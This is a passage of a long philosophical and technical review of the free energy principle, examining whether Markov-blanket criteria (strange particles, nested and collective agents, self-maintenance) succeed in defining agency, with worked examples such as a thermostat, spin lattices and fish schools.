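The program writes fluently while treating its own movements as externally caused. But the variable responds to a down-stroke no matter who makes it, so the variable alone can't be used to tell who is writing.

The handwriting program never calculates expected free energy, because the programmers specified the prior over movements directly. The visual-search program, which moves a simulated eye over a picture of a face, does calculate it. At each stop, the program updates its beliefs in 16 steps of 12 milliseconds each, about a fifth of a second in total. Its estimates of where to look next change as those beliefs become more certain.

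*What is value* describes how evidence builds up in a simulation of this kind, during each stop and from one stop to the next. Uncertainty rises briefly while the eye is moving, because the program has to predict how the image will change with its own movement. The program therefore includes its own actions among the causes it uses to explain its sensory input.

Neither demonstration in the path-integral paper compares the program with a version whose internal states receive the actions directly. The simulations therefore show that such models can write and search, but not that hiding the actions contributes anything.

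### The fish

Friston and colleagues reach the odd conclusion that a fish, as a strange particle, does not know that it is the agent of its swimming. To an onlooker, the fish is searching for food. The fish believes that something is carrying it through the water and, fortunately, delivering food to its mouth. Its beliefs about how the world works come true because its muscles fulfil them.

They allow that a fish might learn which of its neural signals go with which sensations, and so become aware that it can control its actions, or at least their consequences. To recognise itself as the author of those actions, it would need a deeper generative model, with beliefs about beliefs.

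The fish example fits poorly with the claim that strange particles have agency. When Friston and colleagues introduce the belief about action, they write of "a sense of selfhood" and of an "I" that follows from beliefs about "my" actions. But the fish has a belief about its movement and no belief that the movement is its own. Similarly, the boat's controller estimates a value of 1.5 for a cause that might as well be a second current.

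Other researchers disagree about how much to conclude from such a loop. Albarracin (2024), in *Comment on “Path integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things”*, finds concealed active states an intriguing model for phenomena such as consciousness. Sheikhbahaee and colleagues think the link to "sentience" may be premature, depending on what the word means. They grant that conscious brains refer to themselves, but say that plenty of systems that do so may be neither sentient nor conscious.

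### Beliefs about beliefs

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, explain why the fish cannot know that it causes its actions. The internal paths of a strange particle encode beliefs about external and active paths. To represent that it causes its actions, the particle would also need a belief about how its internal paths relate to its active paths, but it has no beliefs about its internal paths.

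In an earlier commentary, *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*, Da Costa and Sandved-Smith (2024) made a start on this by dividing the internal states of a strange particle into a higher and a lower group, with the lower group able to affect the higher only through the blanket. The higher group could then encode a probability distribution over the lower group's states. Those states are the parameters of a belief about the world, so the distribution amounts to a belief about a belief. Their example is a person who suddenly cannot taste coffee, is surprised, and looks inward for the reason.

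The later paper nests one particle inside another. The outer particle has internal states μ₁, which encode beliefs about the surroundings and about the outer actions a₁. The inner particle has its own sensory and active states, and its internal states μ₂ encode beliefs about μ₁. Its "mental" actions change the outer beliefs, for instance by making them more or less confident. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa compare this to attention.

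They then define the sense of agency as a joint belief about the outer interior and the outer actions:

q(μ₁, a₁) = q_μ₂(μ₁) × q_μ₁(a₁)

The first factor is the inner particle's belief about the outer interior. The second is the outer interior's belief about the action a₁. This second belief changes with μ₁, so μ₁ and a₁ can be dependent under the joint belief. If they are independent, the particle has a sense of having no agency. The strength of the sense of agency is the mutual information between μ₁ and a₁ under the joint belief.

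Mutual information is symmetric, though, so it has the same value whether internal states cause the actions or merely respond to them. Telling these apart would require an intervention. A joint probability does not supply the belief about causal direction that the fish lacked.

The measure also behaves strangely as self-knowledge improves, as the boat shows. Let μ₁ copy the drift reading, which has a variance of 4 over time, and put an inner particle inside the controller. If v is the variance of the inner particle's belief about μ₁, the strength of the sense of agency comes to

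½ ln(1 + 0.75v)

The score is 0.69 nats when the inner particle has no information about the current reading (v = 4), 0.28 nats when v = 1, and zero when it has exact information, even though it would then seem best placed to recognise that the boat is steering itself. Measuring the dependence over many occasions, rather than under the belief held on one occasion, would avoid this result but would be a different definition.

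Sandved-Smith and Da Costa propose a test using an experiment called the squares task, in which people act and watch the results to work out which square they control. They predict that the measure will correlate with participants' behaviour. The paper has no data on this, and it leaves the exact conditions under which the nested beliefs exist to future work.

The inner particle could itself be monitored by a third particle inside it, and so on, but each extra layer makes the beliefs more complex and has to improve predictions enough to justify that complexity. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa conclude that the layers stop somewhere, leaving an innermost "cognitive core" about which the system has no beliefs.

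They define agency, as distinct from the sense of agency, as having active paths that depend on internal paths. Almost any active particle meets that definition, including those whose actions directly influence their internal states, so the definition doesn't require an agent's actions to be hidden.

### What the missing influence contributes

The independence at the start of the derivation follows almost directly from the particle being conservative. In any conservative particle, strange or not, the sensory path and the starting values fix both the active path and the internal path, as Friston and colleagues prove on the way to expected free energy. If s fixes μ, then μ is independent of everything else given s, whether or not the active states influence μ. This step therefore doesn't use the condition that distinguishes strange particles from ordinary ones.

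The same fact removes the uncertainty about the action. If s fixes a, the posterior p(η, a | s) puts all its weight on the action the particle takes. The boat's controller was left with a variance of 0.75 because the reading did not reveal what the rudder was doing. In a conservative boat the rudder follows a fixed rule, so anyone with the rule, the starting values and a full record of the drift could calculate every push. The sensory record therefore determines the action, even though the internal states have no direct connection to it.

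The boat example better fits a particle with noise on its actions and none in its interior. If the active states influenced such an interior, the internal path would contain information about the noise that the sensory path lacks, and the independence would fail. A clause ruling out that influence would therefore be useful for this particle. But a conservative particle has no noise on its actions either, so Definition 4 excludes this case.

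Friston and colleagues suggest treating sensory noise as a fast-changing part of the surroundings. The same approach cannot reintroduce uncertainty about actions, because external states would then influence active states directly, which the coupling condition rules out. One could instead count a shaky arm as external and only the command to it as active. But a belief about the arm's movement would then be an ordinary belief about external states, which a particle need not be strange to have.

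A better reply is that planning concerns future actions. The sensory record so far does not determine these, because they depend partly on what the world does next, and Friston and colleagues do treat future sensory paths as random. But the same uncertainty applies to the future actions of a particle whose actions directly affect its internal states.

That leaves the encoded belief, which Friston and colleagues say they define "stipulatively". Under their definition, an internal path that is a one-to-one record of the sensory path is enough, even if no internal process separates the particle's own contribution from the world's. The number that copied the boat's drift is such a record.

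### A thermostat under Definition 4

Having an active state is a low bar. Da Costa, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology*, say that an inert entity such as a rock has none, but that a radioactive rock does. The further clauses of Definition 4 therefore have to exclude the things that nobody would call agents, and a thermostat is a convenient test. Measure each variable as a departure from its normal value, and let the thermostat run as follows:

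- rate of change of room temperature η = −η + a + noise
- rate of change of sensor reading s = η − s
- rate of change of circuit voltage μ = s − μ
- rate of change of heater output a = −μ − a

When the room warms, the reading rises, the voltage follows, and the heater turns down. The equations satisfy the coupling condition, with the room as the external state. The heater influences the circuit only through the room and the sensor, so the clause about hidden actions holds. The thermostat's own states have no noise, which is a fair approximation for an object of that size, and Friston and colleagues think it may hold for all macroscopic particles. The internal path identifies the sensory path, because the third equation makes s equal to μ plus the rate of change of μ. The thermostat therefore meets all three requirements for a strange particle.

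The encoding clause admits a thermostat whose internal state varies smoothly but excludes one whose internal state is only on or off, because many different temperature records produce the same on–off sequence.

Suppose the heater also warms the circuit slightly, which adds 0.1a to the third equation. An active state then influences an internal state directly, so the thermostat is no longer strange. But its internal path still encodes a posterior over the room and the heater together. Given the starting values, the record of μ determines the heater's output through the fourth equation, and the third then gives s. The thermostat therefore no longer belongs to the class that is supposed to have agency, although it has lost none of the beliefs that the theory attributes to it.

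The clause may be harder for animals to meet. Friston and colleagues see a parallel between beliefs about action and *efference copies*, which are copies of motor commands that the nervous system sends to its own sensory areas. If the command itself counts as an active state, then an active state directly influences internal states through the copy, and the animal is not strange. If the copy branches off earlier, from a state that counts as internal, the animal may still qualify. Whether it qualifies therefore depends on where one draws the partition, even though its behaviour is the same in both cases.

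Friston and colleagues do not rule out thermostats, and allow that one with a single degree of freedom shows a weak sort of sentient behaviour. They appeal to a rule from cybernetics that a particle needs enough internal states to match the relevant external states. One version of the rule in the path-integral paper requires at least as many internal states as relevant external ones, which a thermostat with one circuit and one room satisfies. Another requires more, which would exclude this thermostat but not one with a second circuit.

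### Where later work draws the line

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) does exclude the thermostat, but on different grounds. The paper responds to a dispute over neurons in a dish that had learned to move the paddle in the video game Pong. Whenever the cells missed the ball, the experimenters gave them unpredictable stimulation, on the theory that surprise is aversive to such networks. The experimenters called the behaviour sentient, and critics disagreed.

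Friston and colleagues distinguish three kinds of behaviour. In reactive behaviour, such as a thermostat's, the system brings about predicted sensations without anticipating what an action will lead to. In sentient behaviour, which insects might show, the system selects actions by their predicted sensory consequences, and the probability of selecting an action falls exponentially as its expected free energy rises. In intentional behaviour, which mammals might show, the system also works backwards from a goal and penalises actions that would put the goal out of reach. Their simulations suggest that the cells in the dish may be sentient in this sense but not intentional.

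The line between reactive and sentient behaviour depends on whether the generative model covers the consequences of action, not on whether active states directly influence internal states. The smooth thermostat has the coupling of a strange particle but counts as reactive. The dish may count as sentient without that coupling, since the neurons that move the paddle may well connect back to the neurons around them. The path-integral paper presents the handwriting simulation as sentient behaviour, but it becomes reactive under the later paper's classification, because the finger merely follows a trajectory without weighing alternatives.

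*The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026), a review of predictive theories of the brain, also distinguishes reflexes from planning. In its account, circuits like those of a spinal reflex change muscle tone until the sensed stretch matches the prediction. Planning is the further step of choosing among alternative futures by their anticipated consequences.

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), an engineering paper, treats the four-way partition as sufficient to identify one part of a system as the agent. The agent's internal states then plan by assigning each possible control signal a probability that falls as its expected free energy rises. These probabilities are also beliefs about action, but the agent forms them to choose what to do, whereas a strange particle infers what it is already doing from what it senses. An engineer can write the first kind of belief into a program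 and check that it is there. For a system that nobody designed, Da Costa and colleagues claim only that its dynamics can be described as inference. They leave the precise conditions for doing so in more complex systems, including strange and metacognitive particles, to future work.

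## The view that groups of agents form larger agents

The definition of a particle doesn't limit its size. If a cell can be a particle, perhaps an organ made of cells, a colony of organisms, or the whole of life on Earth can be one too. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Markov blankets of life* that things with blankets can assemble themselves into a larger system with its own blanket, so that living things have boundaries within boundaries. Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) explore the idea computationally in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, and hold that blankets emerge at several scales when living matter organises itself into a hierarchy.

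The view is attractive partly because the same description applies at every scale. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* treats a single neuron as a particle whose sensory states are the synapses that receive signals and whose active states are its axon and terminals. Hipólito and colleagues apply the same partition to brain regions and brain-wide networks. Nested blankets also mean that Friston does not have to say what the smallest things are, since the series of things within things never has to end. He illustrates this with the nursery rhyme in which fleas have smaller fleas to bite them.

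### From one level to the next

Friston's procedure for moving up a level has two steps, grouping and reduction. Grouping starts from a table of how strongly each state influences the rate of change of every other. It takes a few densely connected states as an interior and adds their blanket in Pearl's sense. It repeats this with the remaining states until every state belongs to a particle.

Reduction first drops the internal states, because they affect other particles only through their own blanket. It then keeps the combinations of blanket states that decay slowly, which become the states of the next level. Everything faster becomes random noise. *Answering Schrödinger's question* (Ramstead, Badcock and Friston, 2018) describes this as purposeful fluctuations at one scale becoming random ones at the next.

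Suppose a blanket has two variables, b₁ and b₂, each decaying at rate 2 and driving the other with strength 1. Their sum decays at rate 1 and their difference at rate 3, so the next level keeps the slower sum and treats the difference as noise.

This can weaken the separation that the blanket provided. In a chain η – b₁ – b₂ – μ, with the same strengths as in the earlier three-variable chain, conditioning on both b₁ and b₂ makes the outside and inside exactly independent. Conditioning only on the sum b₁ + b₂ leaves η and μ with a correlation of −1/11, or about 0.004 nats of conditional mutual information, because the discarded difference between b₁ and b₂ depends on both η and μ. The remaining correlation is tiny, and Friston draws a new partition at each level instead of reusing the old one, but a blanket at one level doesn't guarantee a blanket at the next. Friston obtains equations of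 the same form at every level by assuming that the discarded fluctuations are much faster than what remains.

In Friston's simulated soup, 896 states form 128 particles, which he compares to large molecules. These form 18 cell-like particles, which form two larger ones. Only five of the 18 have any internal states, and only one of the two largest does. He chose in advance how many internal states to look for at each level.

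In *Parcels and particles*, Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2021) applied the procedure to brain scans of one person watching moving dots. They went from 1,024 small patches of brain to 57 regions, then to five areas roughly the size of lobes, and finally to a single particle. To get the table of influences, they fitted a linear model to the scans, ruled out long-range connections and removed nearly 60% of the rest as redundant. The procedure derives the blankets from this estimated coupling and does not test for conditional independence.

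The final particle, which spans the brain, has eight internal states, 24 sensory states and no active ones. It would therefore count as inert under the path-integral paper's classification. Brains do act, but the person in the scanner had no responses to make, and the data include nothing for the brain to act on.

### Which states become the group's interior

Friston's reduction removes the members' internal states from the description of the group. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* keeps them and divides each member's blanket into an inward-facing and an outward-facing part. In its running example, robot football, the inward-facing part covers what a player senses of its team-mates and does to them, and the outward-facing part covers its interactions with everything else.

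The outward-facing sensory and active states of all the members become the blanket of the group. Its interior consists of the members' internal states, their inward-facing blanket states, and the parts of the environment through which they affect each other. The paper gives three conditions under which such a group is itself an active inference agent:

- E1, blanket-mediated coupling: members influence each other through their blankets and shared surroundings, and never directly from one interior to another.
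- E2, separation of timescales: each member's own inference runs faster than the interactions between members.
- E3, collective steady state: the group and its surroundings together have a steady-state density.

All three are assumptions. They imply, by the same steps as for a single agent, that the group's internal and active states tend to move towards more probable states, which one can interpret as minimising free energy. The derivation also needs the group to have a blanket. The paper says that E1 ensures this, and cites Kirchhoff and colleagues and other earlier work instead of proving it.

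As worded, E1 doesn't seem to be enough, because it restricts only what passes between members. If an opponent intercepts a pass, something outside the team acts directly on the space between two players, which now belongs to the team's interior. A player may also change its view of the opponents by turning its head towards a team-mate. The turn is an inward-facing action, so it is internal to the team, but it directly changes one of the team's sensory states. Every player can therefore satisfy the coupling condition while the team violates it. A proof would need further restrictions on how the inward-facing and outward-facing states affect each other.

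The paper also infers from E2 that averaging over fast fluctuations inside the members should make a large group respond almost deterministically to what it senses. The group would then be close to a conservative particle, and expected free energy would describe its choices. On this view, a group could be a better candidate for agency than its members. But as with neurons, fluctuations that the members share do not average out. Panic, for example, can spread through a whole crowd.

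### A lattice of spins that infers but does not act

Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, noted how little work had tested whether groups of Bayesian agents always form a larger one. They built a case that they could solve exactly. Each agent is a site in a network with a spin of +1 (up) or −1 (down). It sees the spins of its neighbours but not its own, and assumes that a single hidden variable z, also up or down, lies behind all of them. Bayes' rule gives its belief:

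P(z = +1 | neighbours) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζ + γ × sum of neighbouring spins)))

Here γ is the weight the agent gives its neighbours' spins, and ζ is its prior bias towards up. The agent sets its spin by drawing at random from this belief. With γ = 0.5, no prior bias and three of four neighbours up, it chooses up with probability 0.88.

Physicists already use this formula to simulate the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, where γ is the strength of the coupling between spins and ζ is an external magnetic field. So if the agents take turns, the network visits each arrangement of spins with the frequency given by the Ising model. If some of the spins are held fixed, the others sample from the correct posterior given the fixed ones, which is how a Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, performs inference. This inference concerns whole arrangements of spins, which no single agent has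 beliefs about.

Heins and colleagues call the equivalence "very fragile". It fails if two neighbours trust each other to different degrees, or if an agent assumes a separate hidden cause for each neighbour. If all the agents act at once, the network still settles into a stable distribution, but a different one.

Even when the equivalence holds, the network only estimates and does not act. Heins and colleagues call it a "passive agent" and say that this conflicts with the claim that systems are active inference agents at every level. They derive the group-level inference mathematically but do not derive or measure a blanket around the group. The network also has no outside world, since its "data" are the fixed spins of some of its own members.

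### A group that plays a slot machine

Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, simulated a group that acts on something outside itself, a slot machine with three arms. One arm gives the preferred outcome 80% of the time, and each of the other two gives it 20% of the time. A sensory member passes each outcome to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal members, which are active inference agents that already know the odds. Each internal member votes for an arm, and an active member picks each arm with a probability proportional to the votes it received.

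Waade and colleagues then fitted a model of a single agent to the group's outcomes and choices alone, much as a psychologist fits a model to a patient's decisions. They estimated one number, the action precision α, which measures how reliably an agent takes the action it considers best. When they tested the method on known values of α, it recovered those between 0 and 1 well.

A group of identical members had the same α as each member. When α differed between members, the group's α rose with their average, but less than proportionally.

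When the active member always chose the arm with the most votes, the group became far more decisive than its members, especially if it was large. This follows from the law of large numbers. Suppose each of 100 members independently votes for the best of three arms half the time and for each of the others a quarter of the time. Proportional voting then selects the best arm half the time, while always choosing the arm with the most votes selects the best one more than 99% of the time.

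In the last experiment the members wanted different outcomes, and the group's α fell sharply. When one fits a single-agent model to a group whose members have firm but conflicting preferences, the group therefore looks like one indecisive agent. Waade and colleagues acknowledge that different models can produce the same behaviour, and they did not compare their single-agent model with alternatives, such as a model of a vote. Their results show that one can summarise this group as an agent, but not that this is the best description of it.

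The group has a blanket because Waade and colleagues arranged its members by hand to give it one. They did not ask how such an arrangement might arise, and they did not separate the timescales of members and group, which E2 requires.

### A school of fish that finds the dark

*Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) simulates a group whose members infer nothing. It follows an established model of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. Each fish swims faster in the light and slower in the dark, and otherwise stays close to its neighbours and turns the way they do. No fish estimates which direction is darker, but schools still find dark water, and large schools do better than small ones.

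Heins proposes that the school's estimate lies in the differences in speed. If one of two fish is swimming more slowly, the water is probably darker on its side:

difference in speed ≈ κ × (darkness gradient · separation)

The constant κ is negative because darkness slows the fish. Comparing two fish gives only the component of the gradient along the line between them, and adding a third fish off that line gives the rest. Heins combines such comparisons across several patches of the school into one posterior for the gradient's direction and steepness.

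The simulations covered schools of 4 to 256 fish, with 64 runs at each size. In schools of 64, the cosine between the estimated and true directions of the gradient was 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. In schools of 256 it fell to 0.54, partly because the gradient varies across a school that large. Shuffling the speeds among nearby fish reduced the cosine for schools of 64 to almost zero, so the information lies in which fish is swimming at which speed. The uncertainty attached to the estimate was also much too small. In one check on schools of 64, a region that should have contained the true gradient 95% of the time did so only 47% of the time.

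Heins calculates this posterior from the positions and speeds of all the fish and a known value of κ. This shows that the school contains the information, but not that the school uses it. To connect the estimate with action, Heins combined it with the school's previous direction to predict where the school would go next. The predictions got worse as schools grew, although large schools find the dark best. Heins points out that persistence and social forces also steer the school. A fitted relation between the predicted headings and success in finding the dark explains about 90% of the variation across school sizes, but Heins also used the same runs to help select the model.

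The school acts in the sense that it swims towards the dark, though it doesn't alter the light. It is still a hypothesis that the school acts *on its estimate*. Heins neither defines nor measures a blanket for the school, and it isn't obvious where one would be. Heins treats the movement of the school's centre of mass as the school's action. Waade and colleagues had questioned, in discussing an earlier model of schooling, whether a centre of mass could be an active state in the usual sense.

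### The biosphere

*Future climates* (Rubin, Parr and colleagues, 2020) applies the argument at its largest scale, to the whole Earth. It formalizes the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life helps to keep the Earth habitable. It treats the biosphere's metabolic rates as internal states and the solar radiation at the Earth's surface as external. The active states are changes in the greenhouse effect and in how much light the planet reflects, and the sensory states are changes in global temperature driven by the oceans.

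On this account, the biosphere estimates something about the world and also acts on it, because living things alter the atmosphere and therefore the radiation that reaches the ground. However, Rubin and colleagues propose the blanket as part of their hypothesis rather than finding it by testing for conditional independence. Photosynthesis is an obvious difficulty, because plants respond to sunlight itself and not only to the planet's temperature. An external state therefore appears to influence an internal one directly. Counting the light that leaves absorb as another sensory state might solve the problem, but it would change the partition.

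### Choosing the grouping

Someone free to choose which states to group and which averages to keep may be able to find a group agent almost anywhere. For example, if the spins form a square lattice and each responds only to its four neighbours, any patch can be the interior, with the spins bordering it as active states and the next ring out as sensory states. The coupling condition holds because no spin in the patch is next to a sensory spin, and no spin beyond the two rings is next to an active one. If the agents take turns and trust each other equally, the independence condition also holds at steady state.

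A 100-by-100 lattice of spins contains 8,836 patches that consist of a three-by-three interior and its two rings. Many of these patches overlap, and each is a group of active inference agents with a blanket and active states. Hardly anyone would count all of them as collective agents, and if only some are, something other than the blanket must distinguish them.

Friston grants that his procedure is "one of the many ways" to divide a system into particles. Friston and colleagues first intended the brain-imaging method as a practical tool for dividing up the brain, but its foundations, including the question of whether the partition is unique, "proved too involved". Ramstead, Badcock and Friston say that moving between scales changes only the level of description, not the underlying system.

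Friston accepts this variety, holding that no scale is privileged except the one that matters for the thing in question. The choice is still constrained, since the grouping has to follow the actual couplings and the reduction keeps the slow combinations, which physicists use to describe large-scale behaviour. This is a fair answer to the objection that any grouping would do. But the analyst must decide how many internal states a particle should have and which combinations count as slow, and the lattice shows that a great many groupings can follow the couplings equally well.

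Heins suggests a better answer, which is to fix the coarse-graining before testing it. Let C be a rule for reading a belief off the physical state of the school, F the movement of the fish over one time step, and B the change that approximate Bayesian inference would make to the belief over the same step. The school carries out the inference if

C(F(school)) ≈ B(C(school))

The test is whether letting the fish swim and then reading off the belief gives roughly the same result as reading off the belief first and then updating it. If C and B are fixed in advance, a grouping can fail, and an analyst can't make it pass by choosing another average afterwards. Heins has not yet run this test. It would require finding the physical feature of the school that stores the estimate from one moment to the next, and at present only the researcher's program stores it.

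## The view that agency depends on self-maintenance

Two related schools of thought hold that agency depends on self-maintenance. Enactivists, who follow the biologist Francisco Varela, hold that perception and action arise from an organism's self-maintenance. Organisational theorists study how the parts of an organism produce and repair one another. A cell, for example, makes its own membrane and falls apart if it stops, whereas an analyst can draw a Markov blanket around any patch of spins in a lattice, and the spins do nothing to maintain it. Both schools can accept that self-maintenance may leave an organism's inside statistically separate from its outside, but they deny that this separation makes it an agent.

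### Autopoiesis and organisational closure

Varela and Humberto Maturana called the organisation of a living cell *autopoiesis* (self-making). Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, divide the definition into two requirements. The system must be a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network (self-production), and those products must mark the network off as a unit in the space where the processes take place (self-distinction). In a cell, metabolism makes the lipids and proteins of the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the molecules that metabolism needs. A crystal growing in a solution is not autopoietic, because although it assembles itself and may last far longer than a cell, it doesn't regenerate the processes that formed it.

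*Organisational closure*, which enactivists usually call operational closure, extends the idea beyond chemistry. A set of processes is closed if each one depends on at least one other in the set and enables at least one other. An *autonomous* system is closed and precarious, meaning that its processes would run down without each other. A closed system can still depend on its surroundings, as an organism depends on food, air and heat to survive.

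As worded, this definition seems to include a candle flame. Burning gives off heat, the heat vaporises wax, and the vapour feeds the burning, and each of these soon stops without the others. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) uses a stricter version based on *constraints*, which are structures that channel a process and stay much the same while it runs, as an enzyme does in a reaction. A closed organisation produces and maintains the constraints on which its own processes depend. A cell does this when it replaces its enzymes, but the flame does not meet the condition because it depends on a wick that it does not replace.

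### Pendulums on a beam

Kirchhoff and colleagues tried to express autonomy in terms of Markov blankets, but accepted that a blanket alone does not make a system autonomous. Their example is Huygens's pair of pendulum clocks, with the beam they hang from as the blanket. Clamping the beam stops the pendulums from influencing each other. When the beam can move, the state of one pendulum carries information about the state of the other, and in that sense each infers the other. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this *mere active inference*.

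The example doesn't fit the four-way partition well. It associates active states with position and sensory states with velocity. If these are the beam's position and velocity, both pendulums directly change its velocity by pushing on it, but the coupling condition forbids internal states from influencing sensory ones. If small random knocks disturb the pendulums, they also aren't independent even given a full record of the beam's motion, for the same reason as in the three-variable chain.

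*Adaptive active inference*, in contrast, requires a generative model that covers the future consequences of action. A system with such a model can compare courses of action and choose the one with the lowest expected free energy. Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine pendulums that can jump from beam to beam, and suggest that adaptive ones would look for beams whose tiny movements showed that other pendulums were there. They also describe an animal on a riverbank. If it can't swim, it has to anticipate what would happen in the water before going in, because it may drown.

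Part of their argument is that a pendulum's next state depends only on its present one, whereas organisms show dependencies over many timescales. This can't be what separates organisms from pendulums, because the flow in Friston's equation of motion depends only on present values for clocks and animals alike, and an animal's past affects its behaviour through the traces it carries now. The distinction therefore has to rest on the model of the future.

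Such a model is additional to the blanket and has no obvious connection with self-production. A chess program compares the consequences of its moves but does not make or repair the computer it runs on. Kirchhoff and colleagues nevertheless say that the blanket gives organisational closure a statistical formulation, and that "any Markov blanketed system will embody recurrent processes of autopoietic self-generation". Their own pendulum clocks are a counterexample, since neither makes or repairs any part of itself.

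### Boundaries that organisms have to make

Di Paolo and colleagues think that much of this literature confuses autopoiesis with persistence. Friston's derivation assumes the blanket exists, and nothing needs to regenerate it once the system has reached its steady state. An organism, however, produces its own boundary. It also distinguishes itself from its surroundings partly through processes that happen away from that boundary. Bacteria, for instance, have an internal immune system that cuts up the genetic material of invading viruses.

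They also argue that the world often affects an organism's interior without acting through anything like a sensory state, for example through osmosis, gravity and ionising radiation. Osmosis is a weak example, because the water crosses the membrane, and the blanket could include the membrane's state. Radiation is a stronger example, because it damages DNA deep inside a cell, so an external state appears to influence an internal one directly.

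A defender could relabel the damage as a sensory state. But the cell's repair enzymes act on the damage too, and internal states may not influence sensory ones, so the enzymes would have to become active states. The partition would then satisfy the coupling condition again, but the blanket would run through the middle of the cell and could no longer be the organism's boundary. Di Paolo and colleagues themselves class the conflict over boundaries as a challenge that better definitions might resolve.

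A related complaint is that describing organisms in terms of sensing and inference leaves out the world's material effects on them. Drinking water relieves thirst, which is different from receiving useful information about water. Similarly, weightlessness thins an astronaut's bones without the body first receiving information that they should be thinner.

### Organisms that change their own dynamics

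Di Paolo and colleagues consider the conflict over history more serious and call it an incompatibility. Enactivists hold that an agent must have *adaptivity*, the capacity to regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings to avoid courses that would destroy it. On their account, an adaptive act changes the couplings, the parameters or even the set of variables that govern what happens next, whereas a steady-state density requires all of these to stay fixed. They consider the reply that a whole life might be one large steady state, with the organism switching between smaller regimes inside it. They object that this would make everything a person does statistically routine and could not account for someone learning to drive.

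The path version of the free energy principle avoids part of this objection because it requires only a fixed flow, which can include changing parameters if they are treated as states. For example, suppose a thermostat's heater follows −gμ − a, where μ is the circuit voltage, a is the heater output and g is a gain that rises as the device learns. The flow changes if g is treated as a parameter, but the enlarged flow is fixed if g is treated as another internal state with its own equation. Anyone who knew in advance what might change could handle many of the changes that Di Paolo and colleagues describe, such as altered couplings, in the same way.

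The philosopher Kathryn Nave's doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat*, argues that the free energy principle assumes a thing's existence comes down to a set of unchanging parts and rules. She argues that this assumption suits machines, but that organisms depend on replacing their material and on changes in what they can do that no one could have listed beforehand. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, concludes that organisms don't have stable Markov blankets, whether or not such blankets exist anywhere in the world, and that neither does any model that captures what organisms need in order to exist.

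Nave's book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) extends this into a critique of the whole framework. Nave takes the framework's central claim to be that a living system survives by consistently showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. New Books Network's summary of the book places that claim in the tradition of cybernetics, which explains both guided missiles and animals by feedback that keeps something stable. Nave objects that organisms are inherently unstable and have to keep producing themselves through metabolism. The Transmitter reports that Nave looks to *constraint closure*, the idea that separates the cell from the flame, for an alternative.

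Replacing an organism's material does not by itself rule out a fixed set of variables, because a variable such as the concentration of a lipid in a membrane keeps its meaning when new molecules replace all the old ones. Whether a blanket can follow a moving boundary is a separate question. New variables are a harder problem for the blanket. For example, the angle of a butterfly's wing is an important state of the butterfly but has no value for the caterpillar.

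Kirchhoff and colleagues discuss the caterpillar's metamorphosis, and adopt the philosopher Andy Clark's suggestion that the agent is the whole life cycle, with each stage providing evidence for the next. This helps explain why we call the caterpillar and the winged adult one animal, but it doesn't supply a steady state, because an individual passes through each stage only once. A modeller could include wing angle from the start and leave it undefined until the wings appear, but only because entomologists already know that caterpillars develop wings. Nave's objection is strongest for changes that have no such precedent. How many of an ordinary animal's changes lack a precedent is an empirical question.

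### "A Matter of Time"

López-Díaz and Gershenson give Markov blankets a secondary role. They first identify a living organisation by its closure, and only then describe it in terms of probabilities. A blanket can summarise how an organism's variables depend on each other, but it can't explain why those variables belong together.

They start from the physicist Howard Pattee's idea of *semantic closure*, in which a genome helps build the machinery that reads it, and that machinery maintains and uses the genome. They represent this with a diagram of what makes what, with separate roles for manufacturing components and assembling them. They then give each process in the diagram its own time lag, because an enzyme acts quickly, decays more slowly and needs replacing before it fails. They construct a Bayesian network from the timed diagram, and any group of variables in that network has a blanket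 in Pearl's sense.

A blanket of this kind matters biologically only if it corresponds to something the organism does. For each component process, López-Díaz and Gershenson ask whether disturbances reach it through structures that really measure something, whether it affects the rest through structures that really control something, and whether its activity helps to maintain the processes that maintain it. Knowing that variables are conditionally independent doesn't answer any of these questions. They also acknowledge that their network is only one possible statistical version of the diagram, so the blankets depend partly on the modeller's choices.

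In place of a single criterion of agency they distinguish four conditions:

- *Autonomy*: the system regenerates its own constraints while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings.
- *Goal-directedness*: it tends to restore the conditions for its own survival.
- *Agency*: it also uses an internally maintained form of anticipation to adjust its dealings with its surroundings.
- *Open-endedness*: it can rebuild the variables, sensors, effectors and norms that define its future survival.

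A cell that began making a digestive enzyme before the food arrived might meet the third condition. A thermostat fails the first condition because people make and repair it, even if it passes Friston's test for a strange particle.

Several proposed measurements go with these conditions. The index of anticipation, for example, measures both how well an internal variable predicts and how much causal influence it has, because a variable that predicts without affecting anything may be a by-product, and one that has effects but predicts nothing may be ordinary feedback. Agency requires a good score on anticipation, semantic closure, and a mutual dependence between sensing and control.

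López-Díaz and Gershenson apply this scheme to five kinds of system. They describe what they expect and what an experiment would need to find out, but they report no scores.

| System | Expectation | Question for an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic vesicles that grow and reproduce | Reproduction with little closure or anticipation | Do they make their own interpreters, or does outside chemistry drive them? |
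| *Physarum*, a slime mould | Coordination across a single cell without nerves | Do its internal oscillations shape later movement beyond the effect of current stimuli? |
| Xenobots, built from living cells | A borderline case between machine and organism | Can they rebuild the links between sensing and acting after a new disturbance? |
| Multicellular collectives | Agency spread across several scales | Is the collective an agent, or only its cells? |
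| Nervous systems | Spikes and continuous dynamics working together | How do spikes, bodily dynamics and the needs of survival jointly produce action? |

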